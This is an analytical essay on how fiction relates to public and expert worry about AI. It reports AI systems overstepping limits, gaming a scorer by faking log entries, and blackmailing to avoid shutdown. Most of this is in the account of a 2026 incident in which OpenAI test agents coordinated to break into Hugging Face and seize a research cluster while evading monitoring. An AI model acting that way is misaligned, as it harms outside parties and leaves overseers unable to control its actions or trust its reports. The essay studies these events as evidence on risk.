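If stories shape attitudes, people in countries with friendlier fictional robots should be less afraid of real ones. Japan is the usual example. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive Terminator with Doraemon, a plump robot cat and one of Japan's best-loved cartoon characters. Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, was the friendly robot hero of a Japanese comic that ran from 1952 to 1968.

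The evidence on attitudes does not match this comparison of stories. In a study published in 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave 467 people in seven countries the same questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. The Japanese participants were less positive than their reputation suggested. Americans, whose country produced The Terminator, were the most positive, and Mexicans the most negative. About half the participants came from universities and the rest from online groups devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they did not represent their countries. The study casts doubt on the stereotype but does not establish how Japanese attitudes compare with those elsewhere.

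The survey by Kelley and colleagues did not include Japan, but it also found large differences between countries. Asked what feelings AI brought to mind, between 30% and 33% of people in Australia, Canada, the United States and France expressed worry, compared with 14% in South Korea, 11% in Nigeria and 9% in India. South Koreans were the most likely to mention robots, the future or advanced technology, at 38%, so their low level of worry was not due to never having imagined a world full of robots.

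Different stories might explain some of the differences between countries, but so might other factors. South Korea had more industrial robots per worker than any other country, and its respondents often described AI as a convenience they already had at home. Indians and Nigerians may have expected more from economic growth. The online samples in those two countries also overrepresented city dwellers, and Indian panels tend to give agreeable answers. No study has yet separated the effect of a country's stories from the effects of its wealth and its experience of machines.

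### Testing the distraction claim

Zador, LeCun and others had argued that fear of a machine takeover distracted from the harms AI was already causing. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made the same complaint. One of them, from the arts and humanities, said the "wonderful stories" in Max Tegmark's and Nick Bostrom's books made their subject easy to talk about, but did not mean it was the greatest risk.

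"Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025), by University of Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their analysis plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis later. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its present harms, or about its benefits, then asked all of them how concerned they were about both kinds of risk.

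Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This contradicts the claim that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about present harms than about a catastrophe.

The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another. They are less informative about institutions. Parliamentary committees can hold only so many hearings and newspapers have limited space on the front page, so a subject can lose its place there even if nobody has become less concerned about it. The participants also read a few headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage or a childhood of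 watching films. People who say that existential risk takes attention from present harms may still be right about committees or research budgets, but they would need evidence from agendas and spending.

### Whether fear followed films or capability

Pollsters began regularly asking Americans about the dangers of AI too late to measure the effect of *Terminator 2* or *The Matrix*. In a Monmouth University poll in April 2015, 44% said they were very or somewhat worried that artificially intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, 55% said so.

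Films are a poor explanation for the increase, because the cinema audience for the *Terminator* series had been shrinking. *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) earned about $62 million in the United States and Canada, or roughly 7 million tickets at that year's prices, compared with an estimated 49 million tickets for *Terminator 2*. Many more people will have watched both films at home, but it is hard to see why old films would have become more frightening after 2015.

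Better machines are a more likely cause, but two polls nearly eight years apart cannot show when the change happened. The University of Delaware report found that more than half of Americans worried about the same danger in about 2020, when few people had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation. Its wording and sample differed from those of the two polls, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, much of the increase may have come before ChatGPT, perhaps because of the warnings that Hawking, Musk and others began to give in 2014.

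The Pew Research Center has asked Americans a milder question more often: whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally.

| Date of Pew survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

Almost all of the increase came in the first eight months of 2023, when millions of people tried ChatGPT and leading researchers publicly warned of extinction. No robot film of that period had an audience close to the size of *Terminator 2*'s. This timing strongly suggests that people were responding to real systems or to the news about them. Pew's figures cannot separate these two causes, because the new systems prompted much of the news. Pew's question also covers every kind of concern, so someone worried about homework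 or a job counts the same as someone worried about human extinction.

Concern did not keep rising with capability after that. AI systems improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, but Pew's figure stayed at about half. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* likewise found that Americans' views of AI science and scientists did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even as more people used the technology. People may have changed their minds when they first saw what AI could do, then had little reason to change them again because few follow the differences between successive models.

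Knowing more about what AI can do does not in itself make people afraid. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to judge 71 possible developments, from new jobs to an AI that considers humans a threat. The experts generally thought the developments more likely than the public did, but also less risky and more beneficial. Experts have presumably seen many of the same films as everyone else, so exposure to films is unlikely to explain the difference. They may be calmer because they understand the systems better, or because people who expect AI to do harm are less likely to work in the field.

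## AI systems catch up with some of the stories, 2022 to 2026

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that could discuss almost any subject in fluent prose. HAL did this on screen in 1968, but no real system could do it in 2001. ChatGPT ran on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It invented facts and did nothing until somebody typed a message. But comparing Bill Joy's warning with the best available chatbot would no longer have been so reassuring.

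### From laughter to an executive order

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should halt the training of the most powerful AI systems indefinitely, because otherwise everyone on Earth would die. The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News read out the prediction at a White House briefing and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that it did not sound good. People in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre joked about his delivery and then described what the administration was already doing about AI. Nobody discussed Yudkowsky's reasons, so the laughter is a fair example of dismissal. But some of it was a response to Doocy's deadpan wording, and the exchange is not evidence that films had anything to do with it.

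A month later Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three Toronto researchers whose neural network had won the image-recognition contest in 2012, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he had expected machines to become smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or even later, but no longer did. His earlier calm had rested on that estimate, and he changed it when the machines improved. Landymore reports in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating* that Hinton also said he regretted his life's work.

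On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran three of the companies building the most advanced systems. Yann LeCun did not sign. Russell had been the only AI researcher among the four people who wrote the *Transcendence* article in 2014, and in 2019 Bengio had still called super-intelligent systems very far off. The statement included no argument or probability, and critics pointed out that a company may benefit from describing its product as powerful enough to end the world. Even so, the list of signatories made it much harder to attribute the warning to the influence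 of films.

A film had a small part in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to give the government the results of safety tests on their most powerful AI models. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is an AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, he found plenty more to worry about in the film.

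This resembles the story of Reagan and *WarGames*, but the evidence of influence is weaker. Reagan asked a general a question, and the answer led to a directive. Biden's vice-president had called the heads of the main AI companies to the White House in May, two months before the film opened. Reed described the film as adding to an existing concern. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

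American defence officials had been using fiction for some years. Reynolds quotes General Paul Selva, who in 2016 spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", the problem of knowing what was in the mind of a machine that could kill. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators". Lieutenant General John Shanahan told Congress that people had to believe military AI was "real and not just science fiction". All three used fiction to make a technology seem urgent. Reynolds warns that such talk can encourage an arms race and draw attention away from less dramatic uses of AI, such as sorting intelligence and choosing targets, which were already changing how armies fight.

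### What the systems could do by 2026

By 2026 many people were using agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser instead of only answering questions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could complete tasks of about three and a half minutes. "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that METR's test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

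Progress was uneven. In Stone (2025), *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, Bengio described AI systems' ability to plan as "at the level of a child", though improving quickly, and their spatial reasoning as poor. He thought there might never be a single moment when AI reached human level, because it was already far ahead of people at some tasks and well behind at others. The plot of the Terminator films depends on such a moment, and people who argued earlier about when AI would reach human level had often assumed there would be one.

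### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, which helps it decide what safeguards a model needs. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to use a specific flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to see their full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some tasks could not be solved in the permitted way, but the agents rarely gave up.

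Agents with impossible tasks found they could leave messages for one another in a software store they could all access. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate what followed, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The agents shared discoveries, assigned work and set up rules for vetoing one another's plans. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, where they obtained passwords and some private data.

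Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until 19 July, and by then agents had also taken administrator control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own test on 20 July.

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents seemed to be after information about the test's scorer. Early news reports had said they were looking for the answers to the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read that a scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they wanted to know how it worked and how to fool it. The investigators looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it seemed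 to be the main motive for about 60. About 30 seemed to be mainly after solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions.

The agents had misunderstood the test. OpenAI's version did not check how they obtained the flag, so they could have earned full marks without attacking anyone.

These findings about motive are provisional. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could study and could remove confidential details from their report. They had more than a thousand very long records to read, so they relied on AI programs that they described as often unreliable, and they had no time to check in detail how the motives had been sorted. An agent's written reasoning may also omit what caused its behaviour. But some of the agents' actions fit the same explanation. The agent that had organised much of the cheating seemed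 to lose interest in Hugging Face when it found no connection between the company and the programs in the test, although its record ends soon afterwards.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that Russell went further at a conference in November, saying that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. If loss of control means that people can no longer stop a system, OpenAI had not quite lost control, because it could shut the agents down once it knew what they were doing. Until then, it did not know that they needed stopping, a problem Norbert Wiener had described in 1960. One of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people handling a security problem in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI says that its monitoring system would have raised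 an alarm more than a day before the break-in had it been running on these tests.

### How the incident compares with the films

Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, noted that people online were comparing the incident with Skynet, but it shared almost none of the features that make Skynet memorable.

| Feature | Skynet | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
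|---|---|---|
| Malice | Sees people as a threat and tries to exterminate them | Sought a passing score |
| Consciousness | Becomes self-aware | No evidence of any |
| Bodies | Builds killer robots | None |
| A single mind | One system commands all the machines | About 1,200 agents, which sometimes got in one another's way |
| A sudden awakening | Comes 25 days after it goes online | Behaviour developed over two months |

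Most experts whom reporters interviewed rejected the idea that the model was malicious. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, told Scientific American that it "wasn't malicious" and was only doing what its training had optimised it to do. He called the incident an example of a badly specified goal and compared AI to a genie, as Wiener had. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted in Fortune (2026), said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found that agents often tried to get past automatic security checks but very rarely wrote about deceiving people. About 7% of the records contained faked entries, and those the investigators found were small tests of a way to fool the scorer.

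Experts disagreed about whether the agents had gone "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the security researcher Alan Woodward said they had not, because the system did what OpenAI asked and merely cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, provided it did not imply that the model had developed malicious goals. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the AI was in some sense doing what it was told, but argues that this is no reason to play down the incident.

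Hobbhahn's description fits the evidence better than Woodward's. OpenAI had told the agents to use only the intended flaw, and many of them wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be manipulative. But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

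*WarGames* is closer to these events than *The Terminator* is, because its computer also causes danger by trying to win a game. The film's computer can't tell the game from a real war, and understanding the difference would have stopped it. OpenAI's agents often noted that Hugging Face was a real company outside the test, but this did not stop most of them.

Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Tuquero that sentience is not among the causes of such behaviour. Russell said the agents were essentially no different from a chess program that beats him. His comparison shows again why Deep Blue's lack of a mind was not a good reason to feel reassured.

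The agents did not form a single mind either. OpenAI describes them ignoring one another's requests to pause and blocking one another's work. They also lacked HAL's determination to survive. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results would help the rest. Many of these volunteers had little chance of passing their own test by then, so they gave up little. Still, Russell's argument about self-preservation would predict their behavior, since a machine that values survival only as a means to a goal has no reason to protect itself when ending its run would serve the goal better.

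Descriptions of the agents as a society can make them sound more human than the evidence supports. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spoke of three successive "AI civilisations" with acts of self-sacrifice. Ann Dooms, a mathematician at the Brussels university VUB, objected to this framing in a newspaper column and thought OpenAI had encouraged it.

Rodney Brooks predicted that people would meet less troublesome machines first and learn from them. The slow build-up partly supports this. There were early warnings, but OpenAI did not learn from them in time. Its records show that an agent left a note for others on 12 May, two months before the attack.

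Models may also have picked up some of their behaviour from stories about hostile AI in their training text. Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stone that this was one reason models take unethical actions in experiments, including blackmail to avoid being turned off. The best evidence comes from Cameron Tice and colleagues, who reported in January 2026 that they had trained small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Models trained on more documents about misbehaving AI chose harmful actions more often in written test scenarios. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%, and later training weakened these effects without removing them. But the researchers generated the added documents for the experiment, so they did not test the influence of novels or film scripts, and choices in written scenarios may not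 show how a large commercial model would act. Neither report on the Hugging Face incident lists fiction as a cause. OpenAI points to training that rewarded cheating and taught agents to work together.

### Calls to slow down

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on the industry to slow down. According to Veiga (2026), *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, he warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Employees had written a letter on the same theme, "Pacing the Frontier", and days earlier two former Anthropic safety researchers had complained publicly that the danger to humanity was getting too little attention. The danger Amodei described comes from software spreading through networks and doesn't require robots. His warning is also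 a forecast by the head of a company that was still building such systems. The July incident shows that agents could break into some systems, but not that they could control the whole internet.

That month a United Nations scientific panel on AI presented its first report to the General Assembly. According to Hindustan Times, the report treated loss of control as a practical matter rather than a science-fiction doomsday scenario, and defined it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. In 2009, the AAAI panel had traced much the same worry to science fiction. By the UN panel's definition, OpenAI came close to losing control in July, because it could stop its agents but had not reliably constrained them.

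On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another case, in which one of its agents had written programs that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and no harm resulted. OpenAI suspected that training meant to help models resist malicious instructions had caused the behaviour, but it was not sure. The case is mainly useful as evidence that the company could not fully explain what its system did.

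The forecasts also became more urgent. 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, a Bulgarian newspaper article based on a *Daily Mail* report, describes two November warnings. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of losing control of AI within three years and a real risk within six to twelve months. Hinton was due to give European politicians in Dublin a similar warning. He said he had until recently expected such dangers in about a decade and had begun to take earlier dates seriously after seeing Christiano's forecasts, so the two warnings are not independent evidence.

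Writers still referred to fiction, but some now used it to support the warnings. PJ Media's *AI Companies Are Building Models They Barely Understand and Can't Control* (2026), an opinion article from late November, opens with the plot of *R.U.R.* and then says readers have no choice but to listen to the developers. It quotes a report by the news site Axios, whose unnamed sources said OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. The article also suggests that humans have passed on to AI the talent for lying that helped our species survive. Yudkowsky, Zador and LeCun had all warned against assuming that machines share people's evolved motives. The way OpenAI trained the July agents is a simpler explanation for their attempts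 to fool a scorer.

### Those who still reject the film-like reading

Sceptics did not deny that the break-in happened. SmartBrief's *Escape from AI* quoted Oliver Buckley, a cyber security professor at Loughborough University, as saying that the lesson was "not that Skynet has arrived". He thought engineers should rely more on strong containment than on a model's obedience. In *Is AI becoming feral?*, Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez criticised headlines about agents conspiring against their creators and cited a colleague's view that fears of an AI "cyber-Armageddon" were overdone. They proposed calling such systems feral, after tame animals that escape and become worse than wild ones. The word conveys danger without malice better than most film comparisons do, since feral goats can strip an island of its plants without meaning any harm.

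LeCun's main objection in 2026 was technical. In an Alliancy article that September, he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the most extreme dangers are further off than Hinton and Christiano think. But the July agents broke into another company without human-level intelligence in every field, so his argument offers little reassurance about the next few years. Also in September, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, disputed claims that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached human-level intelligence. Marcus doubted the industry's claims but did not conclude that AI was harmless. In 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

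Four AI researchers in Canada and at Google made the fullest case against treating extinction from AI as a global priority, in answer to the 2023 statement. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, begins with the "well-known Hollywood plotline", then examines how an AI might actually cause extinction. It lists three ways one species has wiped out another: competing for the same resources, hunting, and changing the environment. The researchers argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only after somebody had automated everything from mining to chip-making, and robotics was advancing far more slowly than software. An AI could kill vast numbers of people with weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to give it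 control of those weapons.

Richards and colleagues argue that at each of these steps people would see the danger growing and could intervene. They compare the opposing case to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. The wager would justify almost any sacrifice, because an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. They want research on extinction to continue, but at a lower priority than work on dangers such as surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

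Their point about robots and factories still applied in 2026, since the July agents depended entirely on computers that people ran and could switch off. But the events at OpenAI count against the argument about checkpoints, because people there saw an early sign and did not understand what it meant. The comparison with Pascal's wager works only if the risk is tiny, so it does not apply for people who put the risk at 5% or 10%, as many AI researchers do.

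Others doubt the motives that people attribute to AI. Ted Chiang, the science fiction writer whose story became the film *Arrival*, told Stone that he did not find the extinction argument plausible "in the slightest". He thinks its supporters project the values of Silicon Valley start-ups, such as growth above all else, onto machines. Some of them may, but Bostrom's argument about means and goals does not rely on those values. The linguist Emily Bender was more concerned about privacy, the environmental impact of data centres and chatbots that encourage people to kill themselves. She thinks AI companies make their products seem human, so that people imagine a mind that is not there.

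The complaint about distraction also continued. In December 2025, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a talk at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" When somebody objected that people already knew about harms such as chatbot addiction, she replied that she kept hearing about mass unemployment and human extinction instead. Landymore also describes an article in *The Atlantic* by Alex Reisner, who attended the conference and thought that imagined problems dominated public discussion. His examples included Bengio's concern that AI systems might one day deceive their creators. Reisner was right that Bengio had neglected present harms such as fake videos, but AI deception was closer than Reisner thought. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents were faking entries in their own records, though to fool a scorer rather than a person.

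### What surveys of experts found

The people journalists quote may not be typical of their field. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. The median estimate was a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance at 10% or higher. Yet 68% thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. Only about 15% of those invited replied, and people who think about such questions may have been more likely to respond. Even so, Grace's team asked directly about danger, which Etzioni had not done in his 2016 poll.

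Researchers' forecasts had also moved earlier. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, whereas a similar survey in the summer of 2022 had put the date at 2060. ChatGPT came out between the two. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert expected human-level AI by 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. The survey set a high bar for human-level AI, which had to outdo nearly all professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The institute also thought that its experts were substantially underestimating progress.

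Experts can be optimistic overall and still take the danger seriously. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts between August and October 2024, and 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about arguments for AI safety in a smaller study published in early 2025, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's point that very different goals call for many of the same means. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Not knowing the arguments may explain their lack of worry, or they may have ignored the arguments because they saw no reason to worry. Both surveys were conducted before the break-in at Hugging Face, so they don't measure its effect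 on expert opinion.

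## Whether fiction made experts dismiss real risks

In 2009 the AAAI panel wanted to reassure the public that people were unlikely to lose control of AI. By 2023 more than a third of the researchers in Katja Grace's survey put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. An explanation of why experts neglected the danger for so long should also explain why so many of them began to take it seriously. Fiction is one possible explanation for the neglect, and there are at least five others.

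Neglect is a wider term than dismissal. A researcher who examined the warnings and decided that they could wait also left the danger unstudied.

### Six possible causes

| Possible cause | Who should have neglected the risk most | When the neglect should have ended |
|---|---|---|
| Weak systems | People who built AI and watched it fail | When the systems improved |
| Failed forecasts | Veterans of the AI winters | Well after the systems improved, once the field had kept several promises |
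| Fear for reputation and funding | Researchers who lived on grants, more in public than in private | When money was plentiful and a warning no longer cost its author anything |
| Commercial interest | Company staff, more than academics | Not while the money at stake was growing |
| Distrust of outsiders | Established researchers, when novelists and amateurs gave the warnings | When respected colleagues said the same |
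| Fiction | People who associated the warnings with films | When the films lost their audience, or the warnings stopped resembling them |

These causes reinforced one another. Forecasts failed because the systems were weak, and the failures gave researchers reason to fear for their funding and to avoid anyone who talked about superhuman machines. Evidence for one cause is therefore often evidence for another.

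Commercial interest is a poor explanation for why experts dismissed the risks of AI. IBM may have wanted to calm its customers around 1960, but many of the researchers who ignored these risks during the AI winters worked at universities and had little to sell. After 2012 the money at stake grew greatly, yet concern grew too, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Commercial interest may still help explain which experts remained unconcerned.

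Researchers' public calm about when superintelligence might arrive was probably sincere. Etzioni's 2016 poll was anonymous, and nearly everyone who replied still thought it was more than 25 years away or would never come. If they had mainly feared for their reputations, they should have sounded more worried when nobody could identify them. Researchers did have such fears, however. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reports that a paper on deliberately malevolent AI led senior researchers to contact its writers because they worried about the paper's effect on the field's funding.

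Memories of failed forecasts may have made some veterans of the AI winters slower to change their minds about AI risk, but having lived through a winter doesn't predict well who changed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both worked on neural networks through the winter that began in 1987, and they gave two of the most prominent warnings of 2023. Rodney Brooks and Yann LeCun lived through the same winter and remained unconvinced.

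### What three researchers remember

David Krueger wrote *Facing ai extinction* in 2023, after the laughter at the White House briefing, to explain why many AI researchers dismissed the danger. He blamed culture and history. Before 2012, he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime. He already knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but he assumed that researchers must have good reasons for not worrying about it.

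After ten years in the field, Krueger no longer thought so. Several waves of hype had ended in disappointment, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and worked on particular tasks such as driving instead. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and dismiss their worries as science fiction. In his experience, the researchers themselves often didn't know the arguments.

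Krueger's account combines failed forecasts with distrust of outsiders, and in it researchers brought up science fiction when talking about people they already distrusted. His own early assumption also shows how neglect can sustain itself. If every newcomer takes older colleagues' calm as evidence that somebody has checked, a whole field can stay calm when nobody has checked. Krueger has a cause to promote, and he writes *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) as the head of Evitable, a non-profit he founded to help society confront the risks of AI.

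In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio explains why he didn't think about misuse or loss of control for most of his career, which began in 1986. His results seemed so far from human abilities that he expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries. He also supposed that such a distant technology would work quite differently from existing systems, which made it hard to see how anyone could design safety mechanisms for it.

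Bengio read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book and understood the argument that a machine's goals might differ from what people intended. He thought the concern deserved some attention but would matter only in the distant future, and he continued his own research, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its mistakes, but within a month or two he was impressed by its command of language. He then cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

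He also suspects that researchers are drawn to reassuring arguments because they want to believe their work does good and find it painful to think it might help to destroy something. But that desire was presumably as strong in 2023 as in 2019, so it explains his change of mind less well than ChatGPT does.

Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, described the panel's opinion rather than his own in *Intelligence Explosion*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists his talk on 4 January, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" According to his slides, the panel felt that the subject needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside AI and seemed too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

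Selman thought that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. He said the main reason was that machine perception was finally starting to work. For half a century researchers had written programs for reasoning and planning, assuming that something else would tell the program what was in front of it. Nothing could, so even the car that won the 2005 desert race drove around "blind", he said. Once programs could recognise what they saw and heard, the earlier work on planning became more useful.

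The conference also brought insiders and outsiders together. Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not been on the 2009 panel, were due to join the discussion after Selman's talk. The organisers barred the press.

Recollections like these are weak evidence of what caused an opinion. People who have changed their minds look for a reason for their old view, and the one they find may not be why they held it. None of the three could compare himself with a colleague who had never seen a robot film. Selman's account is the closest to the events and probably the least affected by a change of mind, since he still didn't regard a machine takeover as a big worry. All three mention progress in AI as a reason for changed expectations, and none says that a film affected his judgement.

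### What sceptics say

Yampolskiy's paper also tries to list every argument against worrying about AI. It groups 35 objections, from "Too Far" to "We can Always just Turn it Off", under headings such as priorities, technical matters and ethics, but none of the objections is that the danger comes from fiction.

Yampolskiy quotes about three dozen insulting labels that critics have attached to warnings about AI or to the people who give them. Two of them, Brown and Duguid's "Terminator-like fantasies" and the "Frankenstein complex", refer to famous stories. Most of the others accuse people of panic, bad faith, quasi-religious belief or hostility to technology. He picked these examples to make a point, so their proportions don't measure how common each kind of label is. But critics clearly had plenty of labels that didn't depend on stories like *The Terminator*.

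Yampolskiy is an advocate, and he compares sceptics with people who deny climate change. This is unfair to many sceptics, because scientists can measure global warming, but he admits that nobody can test the safety of superintelligent systems that don't exist.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked sceptical and worried experts about the arguments over AI risk. Those who knew less about safety research tended to worry less, and the same pattern appears in answers to particular questions. For example, 41% of those unfamiliar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those familiar with it. Field suggests that public discussion often presents cartoonish versions of the danger, such as the Terminator, while few experts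 read the technical work.

Fiction could plausibly have misled experts in this way, but Field did not ask them about films. About a tenth of his 111 respondents were safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks, so they may account for part of the pattern.

Beliefs about timing mattered at least as much in his results. Experts who thought advanced AI was too far away to worry about also tended to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of 0.33, where 1 is perfect. The correlation with that opinion was 0.23 for being unfamiliar with the idea that very different goals call for similar means. Both correlations are weak, and the sample is too small to say with confidence which is stronger.

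Field also gave each participant one randomly chosen text to read. Three of the four texts were warnings about technology, including extracts from Russell and from Bill Joy's 2000 essay, and the other was an ordinary magazine article about AI misuse. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. If ignorance of the arguments were the whole problem, Russell's extract should have changed more minds. But only 87 people reached this stage, and reading a short passage doesn't teach someone much about a subject.

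O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a much larger survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In June and July 2024, they invited nearly 100,000 people who had written AI papers to take part, and analysed 4,260 replies. One question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

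O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. They also criticise Grace's survey for asking researchers to estimate the probability of human extinction, on the grounds that building AI does not qualify them to forecast it. The two results are compatible, because somebody can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. The 3% also leaves out people whose answers O'Donovan's team filed under alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), safety (1.6%) or human disempowerment (1%). Adding these would give at most 12%, slightly more than malicious use.

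Some answers referred to fiction. One researcher was afraid of people using AI far short of superintelligence for their own benefit, not of a superintelligent machine escaping control in a "HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario". This researcher used two film characters to stand for the whole idea of losing control, and it is unclear from the answer whether they also knew the arguments for that risk. Another researcher complained that people either overhyped AI or saw it as evil, as if everyone lived in a science fiction film. O'Donovan and colleagues do not say how many others mentioned films.

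Respondents' main worries differed more clearly by their expectations about progress. About 5% of those who thought human-level AI was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Among people who thought it was not inevitable, 10% worried most about hype, compared with 2% of the others. Researchers at companies were also more likely than those elsewhere to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Commercial interest could explain this, but it could also be that less worried people tend to take jobs at companies.

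### Comparing the dates

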